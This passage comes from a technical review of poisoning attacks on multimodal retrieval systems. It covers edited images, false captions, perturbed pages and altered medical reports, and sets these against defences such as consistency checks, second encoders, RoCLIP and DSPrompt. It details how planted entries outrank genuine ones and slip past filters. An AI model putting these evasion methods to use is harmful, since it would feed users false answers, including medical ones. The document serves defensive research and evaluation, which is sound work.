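For the operator, the important question is which of the three comparisons still shows a mismatch. The table assumes that the check uses the encoder the attacker tuned against:

| Planted entry | Image with caption | Caption with query | Image with query |
|---|---|---|---|
| MM-MEPA | Agree, because of the constraint | Agree | Agree if the original image is relevant |
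| Poisoned-MRAG, dirty-label | May disagree | Agree | Agree |
| Poisoned-MRAG, clean-label | Agree to a person, less certain to the encoder | Agree | Agree to the encoder |
| MM-PoisonRAG, local | Agree | Agree | Agree |
| Collisio | Tests had no stored captions | Tests had no stored captions | Agree to the encoder |
| PoisonedEye, class version | Depends on the caption | Depends on the caption | Agree across the class |
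| MM-PoisonRAG, global | Likely to disagree | Disagree for most queries | Agree to the encoder |

Wide attacks have a weakness that narrow ones lack, because an image embedding can sit at the centre of all queries but a readable caption can't be relevant to all of them. A check that compares an entry's rank by image with its rank by caption therefore has a reasonable chance of catching the global attack, although nobody seems to have tested this. It is less likely to catch a class attack, because a general caption about lighthouses fits many questions about lighthouses.

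In narrow attacks, perturbing the image towards the query can also restore its match with the caption, without any extra work. If the caption has a cosine of 0.9 to the question and the image has an ordinary cosine of 0.3, the image-caption cosine can be anywhere from −0.15 to 0.69, so checking it is informative. If a perturbation raises the image's cosine to the question to 0.7, the image-caption cosine can't be lower than 0.32, and the entry passes the tourist office's threshold whatever the picture shows.

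An image and caption that match too well might be suspicious, since genuine pairs seldom score above 0.4 with CLIP. An operator could easily add an upper limit to the check, but an attacker who knew about it could stop perturbing the image earlier, once it outranked the genuine ones. Checking with an encoder that the attacker didn't tune against is more independent, though perturbations sometimes carry over to other encoders.

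### When a false caption is enough

Poisoning only the caption largely failed in the tests by Ha and colleagues, but MM-MEPA, which also poisons only the caption, often succeeds. The questions can't explain the difference, because Edemacu and Shokri used the same selections from MMQA and WebQA. The most likely explanation is the scoring rule. Ha and colleagues' retriever compares the query with the image alone, while Edemacu and Shokri assume a weighted sum in which the image has weight α and the caption has weight 1 − α.

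The lighthouse example shows how much this could matter. The genuine entry scores 0.30 on its image and 0.70 on its caption. Three false captions would outrank it under these conditions:

| Image with the false caption | Image score | Caption score | Outranks the genuine entry when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycle | 0.12 | 0.92 | α is below 0.55 |
| Harbour with a small lighthouse | 0.25 | 0.84 | α is below 0.74 |
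| Copy of the genuine photograph | 0.30 | 0.91 | α is below 1 |

Ha and colleagues' rule sets α = 1. Under this rule, the bicycle and harbour images both score lower than the genuine photograph, however good their captions are, and the copy of that photograph can only match its score. The scoring rule is therefore enough to explain why a false caption on a new, less relevant image fails in one system and works in the other.

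Edemacu and Shokri's formula doesn't explain all of MM-MEPA's results. They don't give the value of α they used, and they didn't vary it. Under the formula, a false caption on the right image ranks above the original whenever it is closer to the question, and a caption written to answer the question should nearly always be closer. But with CLIP on MMQA, the planted entry came first for only 40.4% of questions and the genuine one for 57.4%. Either the original captions were already very close to the questions, or the image had nearly all the weight, or the experiment ranked entries in some other way. Their worked example shows images and captions in two separate pools, which fits the last possibility. Testing the same false captions at several values of α, including 0 and 1, would separate these explanations.

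An image-only retriever is also vulnerable to false captions. If an attacker edits the caption of an existing entry, the entry's image score doesn't change, so the system retrieves the entry as often as before. The false caption then reaches any generator that reads captions, and the attacker doesn't have to tune anything.

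## Attacks in which image and caption agree and the content is false

No cross-modal consistency check can detect that a lighthouse photograph has been edited to show a green lantern room if the caption also describes the lantern room as green. A better encoder or captioner wouldn't help, because the image and caption match.

### When agreement is evidence

Agreement between two sources is evidence only if they could have disagreed. *Coherentism, Truth, and Witness Agreement*, a philosophy paper, discusses a crime with ten suspects, including Smith, so the probability that Smith did it starts at 0.1. Suppose each witness names the right person half the time and otherwise names one of the other nine at random. One witness who names Smith raises the probability to 0.5, and a second, independent witness who also names him raises it to 0.9. If the second witness only repeats the first, the probability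 stays at 0.5. If someone paid both witnesses to name Smith, it stays at 0.1.

The same reasoning applies to an entry that passes a consistency check:

$$\frac{P(\text{poisoned} \mid \text{pass})}{P(\text{honest} \mid \text{pass})} = \frac{P(\text{pass} \mid \text{poisoned})}{P(\text{pass} \mid \text{honest})} \times \frac{P(\text{poisoned})}{P(\text{honest})}$$

Suppose one in ten retrieved entries is poisoned, and honest entries pass the check 95% of the time. If poisoned entries pass only 5% of the time, as crude ones like the bicycle might, then an entry that passes has a 0.6% chance of being poisoned, down from 10%. If poisoned entries pass as often as honest ones, the chance stays at 10%. If they always pass, as Ha and colleagues' entries did in one check, it rises slightly, to 10.5%.

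A caption generated from an image draws only on that image and whatever the captioning model learned about its subject in training. Comparing the new caption with the stored one can therefore show that the stored caption doesn't fit the image, but it can't show that the image is genuine.

### Vis-Poison: one edited detail

In Vis-Poison, the attack by Liang and colleagues, the attacker publishes one picture for each target question, controls no text, and doesn't know which retriever, captioner or generator the system uses. An automated process takes a genuine picture that answers the question, edits the relevant detail, and checks that the result supports the wrong answer. Editing works better than generating a picture from scratch, because an image generator prompted for a rare species of bird may produce a generic one.

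The edited picture then has to get through three stages:

1. **Retrieval.** The edit is small, so the picture still matches the question. In a sample of 180 pairs, the embeddings of the original and edited pictures had a cosine similarity above 0.8 in 98.9% of cases. For captions generated from the two pictures, the figure was 88.3%.
2. **Captioning.** The captioner writes a short, honest summary of the whole scene and usually leaves out the edited detail.
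3. **Answering.** The question directs the generator to that detail. Liang and colleagues show this with a picture of a rooster. A model asked for a caption attends to the whole bird, but when asked how many toes a rooster has, it attends to the foot.

The test of the attack used 1,260 questions from WebQA, 140 for each of nine types of edit. Each edited picture went into a store of up to 30,000 photographs from COCO or Flickr30k. One pipeline searched generated captions, using nine captioners, and the other compared the question with the images directly, using three encoders. Both passed only the top image to one of six generators.

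With 30,000 photographs in the store, the whole attack succeeded for 40.16% to 65.40% of questions, depending on the models and the store. Better retrieval made the system more vulnerable. On COCO, CLIP ranked the edited picture first for 66.75% of questions, and the newer Qwen3-VL-Embedding did so for 84.05%. This makes sense because the picture is relevant to the question.

These rates probably overstate the danger for a store that already has a genuine picture of the subject. COCO and Flickr30k consist of everyday photographs, so they contain few pictures that could outrank the edited picture of a particular pub or coin. If the original were in the store too, the two would score almost the same, and the edited one might come first only about half the time.

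The type of edit also mattered. The table shows how often the generators gave the attacker's answer when they received the edited picture directly, averaged over all six:

| Type of edit | Example | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Colour | A pub's red drainpipes become black | 86.9% |
| Replacement | Rembrandt holds a sword instead of a book | 83.0% |
| Sign | A street sign shows a different name | 78.6% |
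| Surface | A spiral on a mantis becomes a star | 76.3% |
| Person | A third medallist gains a beard | 74.0% |
| Shape | A bird's tail becomes shorter than its body | 59.2% |
| Scene | Light falls on an arch from above instead of below | 58.7% |
| Count | A coin has an even number of stars instead of an odd one | 58.0% |
| Layout | A station clock moves from the middle to the far left | 53.9% |

Changing the colour of a lantern room is the easiest kind of edit for the attacker. Changing counts or positions may be harder because the generator has to interpret the image more precisely to produce the wrong answer.

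Being able to answer a question correctly without an image gave the generators only limited protection. They still gave the attacker's answer to 62.4% of such questions, compared with 69.8% of all questions. However, the prompt instructed them to answer based on the retrieved image, so this result partly measures how well they follow instructions. A prompt that allowed them to question the image might give a lower figure.

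### The defences tested against Vis-Poison

Liang and colleagues tested two kinds of filter on 180 edited pictures. TruFor, an image forgery detector, blocked seven (3.89%). For the text filter, a model wrote a caption for each picture, then one tool checked the caption for attempts to manipulate the AI system and a model with web search checked it for false claims. Together, the two checks blocked 41 captions (22.78%). Liang and colleagues don't report how many clean pictures the same filters would block, so it isn't clear how many of the 41 were blocked because of the edit.

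The text-side test had little chance of working, because most of the captions didn't mention the false detail. The fact-checker also had instructions to accept any claim it couldn't clearly refute. The test didn't compare the picture with a caption written independently of it, so it provides little evidence about that kind of consistency check. Such a caption would help only if it mentioned the edited detail. The genuine caption in the tourist office's store, "Port Ellery lighthouse from the harbour wall", doesn't mention the lantern room.

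In another test, the generator received the top three images instead of only the edited one. This lowered the success rate from 70.6% to 63.1%, with drops of 3.3 to 11.1 percentage points for individual generators. The two extra images came from COCO and would rarely have shown the same subject, so the test shows the effect of adding irrelevant images. Adding two genuine photographs of the same subject, such as a red lantern room, might lower the success rate much more.

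### M3Att: reports within the range of honest doubt

M3Att, the attack on medical stores by Yang and colleagues, pairs a real scan with a false report, so there is a mismatch to find. The difficulty is that the report stays close to what an honest doctor might have written. Yang and colleagues argue that obvious errors work poorly because a capable model knows enough medicine to correct them. They therefore have a language model alter reports in three ways:

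- **Severity:** a "massive" finding becomes "moderate", or a normal one becomes slightly suspicious.
- **Diagnosis:** the report names a disease that looks similar on the scan and is about as likely, such as pulmonary oedema instead of viral pneumonia.
- **Recommendation:** an immediate CT scan becomes a follow-up in six months, or a normal report gains a warning that cancer can't be ruled out.

The system finds entries by comparing the user's scan with the stored ones. Yang and colleagues can't predict which scans users will submit, so they sort a sample of similar scans into 40 clusters. For each cluster, they perturb one scan towards the centre, changing no colour value by more than 16 out of 255. The 40 poisoned entries make up less than 1% of the store. On IU-Xray with CLIP as the retriever, a poisoned entry ranked first for 32.56% of queries and was in the top five for 75.87%.

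The effect on answers varied. GPT-4o answered yes/no questions about IU-Xray, graded on a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect. It scored 89.64 with a clean store, averaged over retrievers, and 77.88 with the poisoned store and CLIP as the retriever. On the questions for which the system retrieved a poisoned entry, it scored 61.50, below the 67.36 it scored with no retrieval. But Yang and colleagues give no clean-store score for those questions, which may have been harder than average.

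They also asked two doctoral students in medicine to find altered reports in a pool of 200. The average F1 score was 0.49 when 20 of the reports were altered and 0.09 when two were. Much of that drop is to be expected when altered reports are rarer. A reader who caught half of the altered reports and wrongly flagged a tenth of the others would score 0.42 in the first case and 0.09 in the second.

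**The consistency test.** Yang and colleagues also tried an image-with-caption check, which removes entries whose scan and report have a low cosine similarity. The table shows how often a poisoned entry still reached the top results on IU-Xray, in percent:

| | Ranked first | In the top three | In the top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 32.56 | 60.69 | 75.87 |
| Image-with-caption check | 29.87 | 50.78 | 57.89 |

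Yang and colleagues conclude that the success rate is largely unchanged, but the rate for the top five fell by 18 percentage points, more than with any of the other six defences they tested. If the check had removed honest and poisoned entries at the same rate, the poisoned share of the store would have stayed the same, and success would probably have changed little. The check therefore seems to have had some effect. They don't report the threshold, how many honest entries were removed, or which encoder computed the similarity, though it may have been the CLIP model used for retrieval.

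### Why encoders struggle with medical reports

Even encoders trained on chest X-rays often fail to tell a true report from a false one. In *Bringing CLIP to the Clinic*, Ko and Park (2025) gave encoders a scan with two reports, the true one and a version that denied or left out a real finding. The table shows the percentage of cases in which each encoder scored the true report higher on Open-i (also known as IU-Xray). Guessing would score 50%.

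| Encoder | Finding denied | Finding left out |
|---|---|---|
| GLoRIA | 59.6 | 35.0 |
| BioViL | 60.5 | 58.3 |
| BioViL-T | 60.9 | 62.6 |
| CLIP trained on X-rays | 62.7 | 62.6 |
| CXR-CLIP | 72.2 | 68.7 |
| Ko and Park's model | 96.4 | 73.8 |

Ko and Park trained their model on reports with false denials, and they suspect that it partly learned to spot unnatural wording. None of these encoders is general like the original CLIP, which would probably do worse. M3Att's changes are also subtler than denying a finding outright. *Bi-MCQ* (2026) concludes from earlier work that medical encoders need explicit training to distinguish presence, absence and uncertainty, and M3Att often changes a report from one of these to another.

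Part of the problem is that the same report can fit many scans. In the MIMIC training data, the report "No acute cardiopulmonary process" appears 15,829 times. *Rethinking Contrastive Targets in Radiology Language-Image Pretraining* (2026) points out that CLIP's training treats each image as having exactly one matching text. Training therefore pushes a scan's embedding away from those of other reports that are also true of it.

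Diseases that look alike are difficult even for specialised encoders. In *A Vision-language Framework for Comparative Reasoning in Radiology* (2026), an encoder trained on CT scans was right 52.26% of the time when distinguishing between a collapsed lung area, pneumonia and a tumour blocking an airway. The framework's own model was right 57.29% of the time.

A more promising check compares individual findings. In *Multimodal Error Detection in Chest X-ray Reports* (Cheng, Wen and Lu, 2026), an image classifier scores a scan for nine findings, and a small language model compares the scores with the report. When tested on 524 pairings of real reports with scores from other patients' scans, the model judged 98.5% correctly, compared with 80.5% for keyword rules given the same information.

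This measures how well the model detects disagreement with the classifier, which may itself be wrong. M3Att could also avoid much of what this check looks for. The scores don't record severity, so changing "massive" to "moderate" would make no difference. A score between 0.2 and 0.6 counts as neither high nor low, so it can't contradict a report, and doubtful findings are likely to fall in that range.

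### Pages that have no caption

Some systems store each page of a document as a screenshot without a caption and compare the query directly with the image. A consistency check can then only compare the image with the query, and the attacker's page must already match the query to be retrieved.

In *One Pic is All it Takes*, Shereen, Ristea and colleagues (2025) attacked such a system by perturbing a single irrelevant page to get it retrieved and to make the generator give a chosen answer. The table shows how often retrieval succeeded in a store of 1,000 pages when the attacker had full access to the models. The ranges cover three generators, and each one-question figure comes from only five starting pages.

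| Retriever | One question: ranked first | One question: in the top five | All questions: ranked first | All questions: in the top five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 100% | 100% | 90–98% | 99–100% |
| ColPali | 40–60% | 80–100% | 0% | 5–6% |
| GME | 60–80% | 100% | 0% | 13–19% |

ColPali and GME are newer models designed or fine-tuned for retrieving pages. Shereen and colleagues found almost no modality gap in either, which makes it harder for one image to lie close to every question.

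Pages tuned against other models never reached the top five. An attacker without access to the models did better by asking an image generator for a page with the false claim printed on it. GPT-5's pages ranked first in 20% to 40% of runs. When an answering model received one directly, its answer and the attacker's had an average similarity of 0.63 to 0.88, where 1 means identical. Gemini's pages ranked first more often, in 60% to 100% of runs, but the answers had a similarity of only 0.40 to 0.55. Tuned pages that had failed to transfer scored about 0.46, so Gemini's pages seem to have had little influence on the answers.

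Shereen and colleagues also had three vision-language models judge whether the retrieved page was relevant to the question. Two of the three gave the perturbed pages scores close to 0. An attacker could fool a particular judge by tuning the page against it, but the attack didn't carry over to the other judges. The pages were easy to reject because they had nothing to do with the question. A page on the right subject with one false figure would be relevant, so a judge of relevance would probably accept it.

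The operator could also extract the text from each page and use it as a caption. Because this text comes from the image, it can't show that a printed claim is false, but it could expose a perturbed page about an unrelated subject, which would rank high by its image and low by its text. Nobody seems to have tested this. Screening the extracted text for hidden instructions is less promising. *Walking the Embedding Space* (2026) points out that such a screen flags everything when every legitimate image is a page of text, and that instructions built into the pixels leave no text to extract.

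### Finding a source the attacker doesn't control

The operator could have a model answer the user's question from the retrieved image, then check that answer instead of a general caption. For the edited lighthouse, the model would say that the lantern room is green. This puts the claim into words that a fact-checker can examine, though it doesn't show that the claim is false. Liang and colleagues didn't try this, but it might catch more edited pictures than checking captions does, because their text-side test frequently blocked older attacks that stated their false claims in text.

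A check could also compare the model's answer with the one it gives from memory, but this would cause many false alarms. The six generators in the Vis-Poison tests answered 49.3% of the questions correctly from memory and 83.6% with the genuine picture. So for at least 34% of questions, the genuine picture corrected a wrong answer or supplied a missing one. A check that flagged every conflict with memory would reject many of these pictures, unless the model had given no answer from memory.

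Defences such as IRAG need several independent reference photographs, because ten cropped copies of one edited photograph are no better than one. *GuardRAG* (2026), which defends text stores by looking for suspicious clusters among the retrieved documents, notes that honest documents with similar content can look like a coordinated attack. Attackers can also fake independence. In *ToxicRAG* (2026), a single planted document cites several supposedly independent authorities.

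Genuine photographs can also differ, for example if someone has repainted the lantern room. For a patient's scan, there may be no other image from the same day.

Vis-Poison has a particular weakness because each edited picture has an original. The edited picture and its original have very similar embeddings, so a search for near-duplicates should find the original if it is in the store or on the web. Comparing the two would show what had changed, though the operator would need upload dates or a trusted source to tell which came first. An attacker could keep the original from being found by editing an unpublished photograph.

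A source outside the retrieval store helps only if it covers the detail and the attacker can't alter it. People often look at a photograph because nobody has written the detail down. Attackers may also poison the outside evidence. *Adversarial Robustness of Retrieval-Based Fact-Checking* (2026) studies attacks that plant evidence to make a fact-checker return a particular wrong verdict, and a web search is open to the same problem.

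Sometimes content can be checked against an authoritative record. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026) tested layered defences on a text-only system that answers questions about building rules. In some tests the defences cut the attack's success rate to zero, but they did so by filtering out sources by origin and refusing to answer, without recognising which content was false. The study concludes that people still have to check values against the regulation itself. For a chest X-ray, the equivalent of the regulation would be the signed report in the hospital's own records, as long as updates to the store can't overwrite it.

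## Using a second encoder, altered inputs or a retrained retriever

A perturbation changes an image's embedding but not what it visibly shows. A defender can try to exploit this by scoring the image with a different encoder, scoring altered copies of it, or retraining the retriever so that the perturbation stops working. These methods don't help against realistic edits, which don't rely on a perturbation.

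### Checking with a second encoder

The operator ranks the entries again with a second encoder and flags any that rank near the top with the retriever's encoder but far down with the second. This check works only if perturbations don't transfer, meaning that an image tuned against one encoder doesn't also score highly with another.

Ha and colleagues tuned images against CLIP and tested them on OpenCLIP, a separately trained model of the same type. They describe their local attack as highly transferable. However, its images show what the false caption describes, so the system often retrieves them without any tuning. The table separates the two effects. It shows how often the planted entry was among the results, in percent, when the retriever returned one entry on MMQA and two on WebQA:

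| Benchmark and caption writer | CLIP, untuned image | CLIP, tuned image | OpenCLIP, untuned image | OpenCLIP, image tuned on CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMQA, GPT-4 | 36.0 | 88.8 | 44.8 | 52.8 |
| MMQA, Mistral-7B | 25.6 | 100.0 | 24.8 | 69.6 |
| WebQA, GPT-4 | 58.1 | 99.8 | 58.8 | 82.6 |

In the first row, tuning added 52.8 percentage points with CLIP but only 8.0 (ten of the 125 questions) with OpenCLIP. In the other two rows, nearly 60% of the gain carried over to OpenCLIP. The tuning may have been less thorough in the first row, the only one where the rate with CLIP stayed well below 100%.

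These figures give a rough idea of what one checking encoder could achieve. Suppose the system accepts an entry only if CLIP and OpenCLIP both rank it first. In the first row, the planted entry would pass for 42% to 53% of questions, depending on how much the two encoders' results overlap, compared with 89% for CLIP alone. In the second row, it would pass for 70%. In a clean store, CLIP ranked the genuine entry first for 83% of the MMQA questions and OpenCLIP for 85%, so requiring both would keep it for between 68% and 83%. Even if none of the attack transferred to the second encoder, many planted entries would pass because their pictures are on the right subject.

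Attacks on many questions at once transfer less well. Ha and colleagues' global image works because CLIP embeds it among texts instead of among other images. OpenCLIP embeds the same image among other images, so it loses that advantage. Shereen and colleagues likewise found that document systems withstood attacks on all questions when the attacker had no access to the models. A second encoder is therefore most useful when an image is retrieved only because of its perturbation, as with an irrelevant page or an image that started as random noise.

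Testing an attack on several retrievers doesn't always show that images made to fool one will fool another. Liu, Yuan and colleagues tested Poisoned-MRAG on several retrievers, but they seem to have tuned the images separately for each.

Adding more encoders helps only if they fail on different images. Suppose a perturbation fools each extra encoder half the time, independently, and each encoder flags 5% of honest entries. If any one of three extra encoders can flag an entry, 12.5% of poisoned entries pass, but the encoders also flag 14% of honest ones. If two of the three must agree, false alarms fall to 0.7%, but half of the poisoned entries pass, the same as with one extra encoder. Real encoders learn from similar web data, so their mistakes probably overlap and the gains would be smaller.

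An attacker who knows which encoders the operator uses could also tune one image against all of them. Picking the encoders at random, as *MirrorCheck* does, would make this harder.

### Scoring altered copies of the image

A perturbation depends on precise pixel values, so blurring, compressing or cropping the image may undo it. A check based on this would run as follows:

1. Score the retrieved image x against the query.
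2. Make m altered copies, a₁(x) to aₘ(x), for example by compressing the file or blurring the picture slightly.
3. Score each copy against the same query.
4. Flag the entry if the score drops by more than honest entries' scores usually do.

With f as the image encoder, the drop is

$$D = \cos\big(q, f(x)\big) - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\cos\big(q, f(a_j(x))\big)$$

To use invented scores, light compression might lower the score of the genuine lighthouse photograph from 0.30 to 0.28 and that of a perturbed bicycle image from 0.60 to 0.20. Cropping is riskier because the lighthouse is small in the tourist office's harbour photograph, and a crop that cuts it out could halve a genuine entry's score. Blurring could do the same to a photograph of a timetable or a street sign.

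Zhou, Wang and colleagues describe a similar trade-off in models that answer questions about images, in *Defending LVLMs Against Vision Attacks Through Partial-Perception Supervision*. Cropping an image can disrupt attacks on these models, so some defences have the model answer from several altered copies and take the majority answer. But cropping also removes part of the picture, which makes answers about clean images worse. Zhou and colleagues instead use the model's answers from partial images to supervise its answer about the full image.

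Ha and colleagues tested a detector from 2017 and found that it could hardly tell poisoned entries from clean ones. It simplifies an image, for instance by blurring it or reducing its range of colours, and measures how much a model's output changes. At the "average" threshold, with one entry retrieved, it flagged 44.8% of clean entries, 43.2% of tuned local entries, and 48% to 49% of global ones. At the "max" threshold, it flagged nothing. The reported rates for clean entries and for untuned poisoned entries are identical in every setting, which is odd for different images and may be a copying error. The detector was designed for image classifiers, where a tiny change can flip a label, and it may suit similarity scores less well.

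Purification is a stronger alteration that reprocesses an image to remove any perturbation in it. Liu, Yuan and colleagues purified all 335,135 images in one store. The success rate of their clean-label attack fell by 66 percentage points, but accuracy without an attack also fell, from 82% to 70%. The processing took about 23 hours on four A100 data-centre graphics cards, or roughly one second per image on each card. An operator might lose less accuracy by using the purified copies only to compare scores and passing the original images to the generator.

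Rewording the question offers very little protection. When Ha and colleagues paraphrased the MMQA questions, CLIP ranked the tuned entry first for 85.6% of them, down from 88.8% with the original wording.

An attacker who expects altered copies can tune the image so that its average score across many alterations stays high. This is harder and may need a more visible perturbation. The detector missed Ha and colleagues' images even though they weren't tuned this way.

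### RoCLIP: matching each image with a different caption

RoCLIP began as a method for training CLIP on data that might contain poisoned pairs. Ordinary training pulls every image towards its own caption. RoCLIP keeps a large pool of random captions and, every few passes through the data, pairs each image with the most similar caption in the pool instead. A picture of an aeroplane with a planted caption about sheep would then usually be paired with a caption about another aeroplane, so the encoder is less likely to learn the false association. RoCLIP also makes random changes to the images and texts. In its original tests, the success rate of targeted poisoning fell from 93.75% to 12.5%, and that of backdoor attacks fell to zero.

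In the later paper *Perturb and Recover*, Singh (2026) reports that backdoor defences that rely on altering the training data in this way, including RoCLIP, are easy to break. Singh instead repairs a poisoned model after training by pushing its encoders away from their poisoned state, while using the usual CLIP loss to preserve their performance.

A system can re-rank retrieved results using the caption substitution from RoCLIP's training method, although the training method itself doesn't directly protect a retrieval store. For each retrieved image, the system finds the most similar text in the store and uses it in place of the stored caption. If an ordinary photograph of a bicycle had a caption about a green lantern room, a caption about bicycles would replace it, removing the false claim.

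Zhang and colleagues anticipated this defence in PoisonedEye. If the planted text is the closest text in the store to the planted image, re-matching gives the image its own false caption back. Their adapted attack therefore minimises two distances at once:

$$(1-\beta)\,\|e_q - e_d\|^2 + \beta\,\|v - t\|^2$$

Here e_q and e_d are the embeddings of the query and the whole planted entry, v and t are the embeddings of the entry's image and text, and β weights the match between image and text. Liu, Lai and colleagues reused this attack with β set to 0.4. They say that Zhang and colleagues found RoCLIP reduced the attack's success rate by only 38.11%.

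### DSPrompt: training the retriever against an attacker

Liu, Lai and colleagues propose changing the retriever instead of screening its results. They argue that a genuine entry scores highly because of its content, while a perturbed one does so because the encoder is too sensitive to tiny changes in its input. Training that reduces this sensitivity should therefore remove the false match and keep the genuine one. Earlier researchers made CLIP's image encoder more robust by fine-tuning it on perturbed images. DSPrompt, the method Liu, Lai and colleagues propose, leaves the encoder's weights unchanged and adds soft prompts, which are short lists of trainable numbers.

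The method adds prompts to every layer of both the image encoder and the text encoder. Within a layer, the prompts interact with the representation of the input, and the method removes them before the next layer. Each early layer gets one prompt, each middle layer two and each late layer four, because the late layers do most of the matching between images and texts. The prompts increase the number of parameters by less than 1%.

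Training works as a contest between an attacker and a defender:

1. For each training question, take the entry that the original encoder ranks first in a clean store.
2. Create two poisoned entries for the question. For each one, choose the false text that scores highest with the current retriever, then perturb an ordinary image to raise the score further.
3. Adjust the prompts so that the genuine entry scores above the poisoned entries and above the entries for other questions.
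4. Repeat, creating new poisoned entries against the adjusted retriever.

In symbols, θ stands for the prompts, s_θ for the retriever's score, d⁺ for the genuine entry and L for the training loss:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}\big[L(\theta;\, q, d^{+}, \tilde d)\big], \qquad \tilde d = \arg\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon,\; t}\ s_\theta\big(q, (x+\delta,\, t)\big)$$

The method is called min-max training because the attacker maximises the poisoned entry's score and the defender minimises the resulting loss. Another term in the loss penalises the prompts for moving the embeddings of clean queries and entries away from where the original encoder put them. Because the "genuine" entry in step 1 is the one the original encoder ranks first, the method also preserves the mistakes that encoder makes when there is no attack.

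After training on 5,000 questions, the operator re-embeds the whole store with the prompts in place. On Places365, poisoned and clean entries had almost equal average similarity to the query before this change. The new embeddings lowered the average to 0.53 for poisoned entries and 0.64 for clean ones.

Liu, Lai and colleagues describe retrieval with DSPrompt as being as efficient as before, but it was slower in their tests. A query took 3.6 seconds without a defence, 6.7 with DSPrompt and 11.1 with RoCLIP re-ranking. They attribute DSPrompt's extra time to the prompted encoder, though it's surprising that so few new parameters would add three seconds.

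### How RoCLIP and DSPrompt compare

Liu, Lai and colleagues tested both defences against three published attacks. In the table, "relevance kept" compares the top three results with those of the undefended retriever, using the original encoder's similarity scores. "Same answer" is the share of answers that match the generator's answers from clean entries. All figures are percentages.

| Attack and dataset | Defence | Planted entry first | Attack success | Relevance kept | Same answer |
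|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedEye, Places365 | None | 82.30 | 81.15 | – | 17.70 |
| | RoCLIP | 25.75 | 26.03 | 80.26 | 70.96 |
| | DSPrompt | 6.71 | 6.66 | 98.84 | 93.18 |
| PoisonedEye, ImageNet | None | 71.40 | 62.67 | – | 39.84 |
| | RoCLIP | 57.56 | 32.30 | 73.23 | 60.10 |
| | DSPrompt | 4.40 | 4.40 | 99.23 | 95.40 |
| MM-PoisonRAG global, WebQA | None | 73.00 | 87.00 | – | 14.74 |
| | RoCLIP | 67.00 | 38.00 | 74.70 | 17.00 |
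| | DSPrompt | 0.28 | 0.64 | 69.54 | 80.21 |
| Poisoned-MRAG clean-label, InfoSeek | None | 100.00 | 60.00 | – | 30.00 |
| | RoCLIP | 83.00 | 58.00 | 74.70 | 56.00 |
| | DSPrompt | 18.00 | 12.00 | 92.88 | 70.00 |

RoCLIP did best on Places365, even though the attack there was adapted to beat it. It barely changed the success rate of the clean-label attack, which makes sense because a clean-label image fits its false caption, so that caption may well be the closest text in the store. On WebQA, RoCLIP more than halved attack success, but only 17% of answers matched the clean ones. The system was still almost useless, which is the goal of a global attack.

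DSPrompt did much better on all four benchmarks, though its advantage is less certain on InfoSeek, which had only 50 tasks. RoCLIP's improvement there, from 60% to 58%, is a difference of one task. DSPrompt's 12% is six tasks, and with a sample this small the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 24%. According to the text, DSPrompt reduced the share of queries with a planted entry in first place to single digits on all four benchmarks, but the figure on InfoSeek was 18%.

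The scoring also raises questions. With RoCLIP on InfoSeek, 58% of answers counted as attack successes and 56% as matching the clean answer. If both rates cover the same 50 tasks, at least seven answers counted as both. RoCLIP's "relevance kept" figure is 74.70% on two datasets, which suggests a copying error.

How much DSPrompt harms answers depends on the dataset. On Places365, nearly every answer matched either the clean answer or the attacker's, so the defence itself did little damage. At least 19% of answers on WebQA and at least 18% on InfoSeek matched neither. Some of these may be harmless differences in wording, but others may be correct answers that the defence spoiled. Testing DSPrompt on a store with no poison in it would show how many correct answers it spoils.

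Liu, Lai and colleagues describe the global and clean-label attacks as unseen, meaning that DSPrompt didn't train on them. This is only partly true of the global attack, because one of the 26 text templates used to create poisoned entries during training is almost word for word the caption that Ha and colleagues plant. DSPrompt may therefore have learned to push down that wording as well as the perturbed image, which could help explain the 0.64%. DSPrompt's weakest result was against the clean-label attack.

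The generator in these tests received only the retrieved captions and the user's own picture. The planted images affected retrieval but could not mislead the generator directly, so the results don't cover attacks that put the false information in the planted image itself. They also don't show how DSPrompt compares with IRAG, since RoCLIP was the only other defence tested.

### What a fair test needs

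The biggest gap in the evidence for DSPrompt is that the attackers in the final tests didn't tune their images against it. They used the settings from the original attack papers, and the only adapted attack was adapted to RoCLIP. Adding prompts changes the encoder, so an image tuned against the original CLIP has to work on a different encoder, and some of the improvement may come from that change alone. In a shorter training run on Places365, prompts in only the first four layers reduced attack success from 66% to 18%, compared with 15% for prompts in every layer.

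An adaptive test would give the attacker the trained prompts and let them perturb images for as long as they liked. DSPrompt's training already includes such an attacker, but it tunes each image for only 20 steps, while the attacks used for testing run for 100 to 500. The evaluation could easily add a stronger version and report how often it succeeds against the finished retriever. To test a consistency check, the attacker should try both to rank first and to pass the check, or all the checks at once if the system combines several.

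A fair test also has to measure how many honest entries the defence flags, with the threshold set before the attack. If the defence changes rankings without flagging entries, the test should instead measure how many correct retrievals and answers are lost in a clean store.

Finally, the test should measure attack success with and without the defence, because attacks can still succeed often when the detection rate is high. Suppose a check catches 80% of poisoned entries and the attacker plants five for one question. If the check's misses are independent, at least one entry gets through 67% of the time, and one may be enough to change the answer.

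The studies that tested defences on retrieval systems meet these requirements only in part:

| Defence tested | Attack tuned against the defence | Effect on honest entries or answers | Attack success with and without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image-with-caption check (Ha and colleagues) | No | 5% of entries flagged | No, only the detection rate |
| Simplified copies of images (Ha and colleagues) | No | 44.8% of entries flagged at one threshold, none at the other | No, only detection rates |
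| RoCLIP re-ranking (Liu, Lai and colleagues) | Yes, on Places365 and ImageNet | Measured only with poison in the store | Yes |
| DSPrompt (Liu, Lai and colleagues) | No | Measured only with poison in the store | Yes |

Liu, Yuan and colleagues measured how purification changed both attack success and clean accuracy. An operator needs both figures to weigh the defence's benefit against any loss of accuracy. To complete the test, they would need to repeat it with images tuned to survive purification.

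## False alarms from noisy but honest captions

A caption can be truthful and still match its picture poorly. Many captions include facts that no picture could show, and others contain almost no detail. A check that compares image and caption may flag both kinds, and most retrieval stores will hold far more of these captions than poisoned entries.

### Why honest pairs disagree

Here are five invented entries that an image-with-caption check might wrongly flag:

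| Kind of entry | Picture | Stored caption | Cause of the mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| News | A woman speaking at a lectern | "Councillor Maren Oakes opens the ferry inquiry on Tuesday" | The name, the event and the day aren't visible |
| Web page | Cliffs above a beach | "header-image-3" | The text describes nothing |
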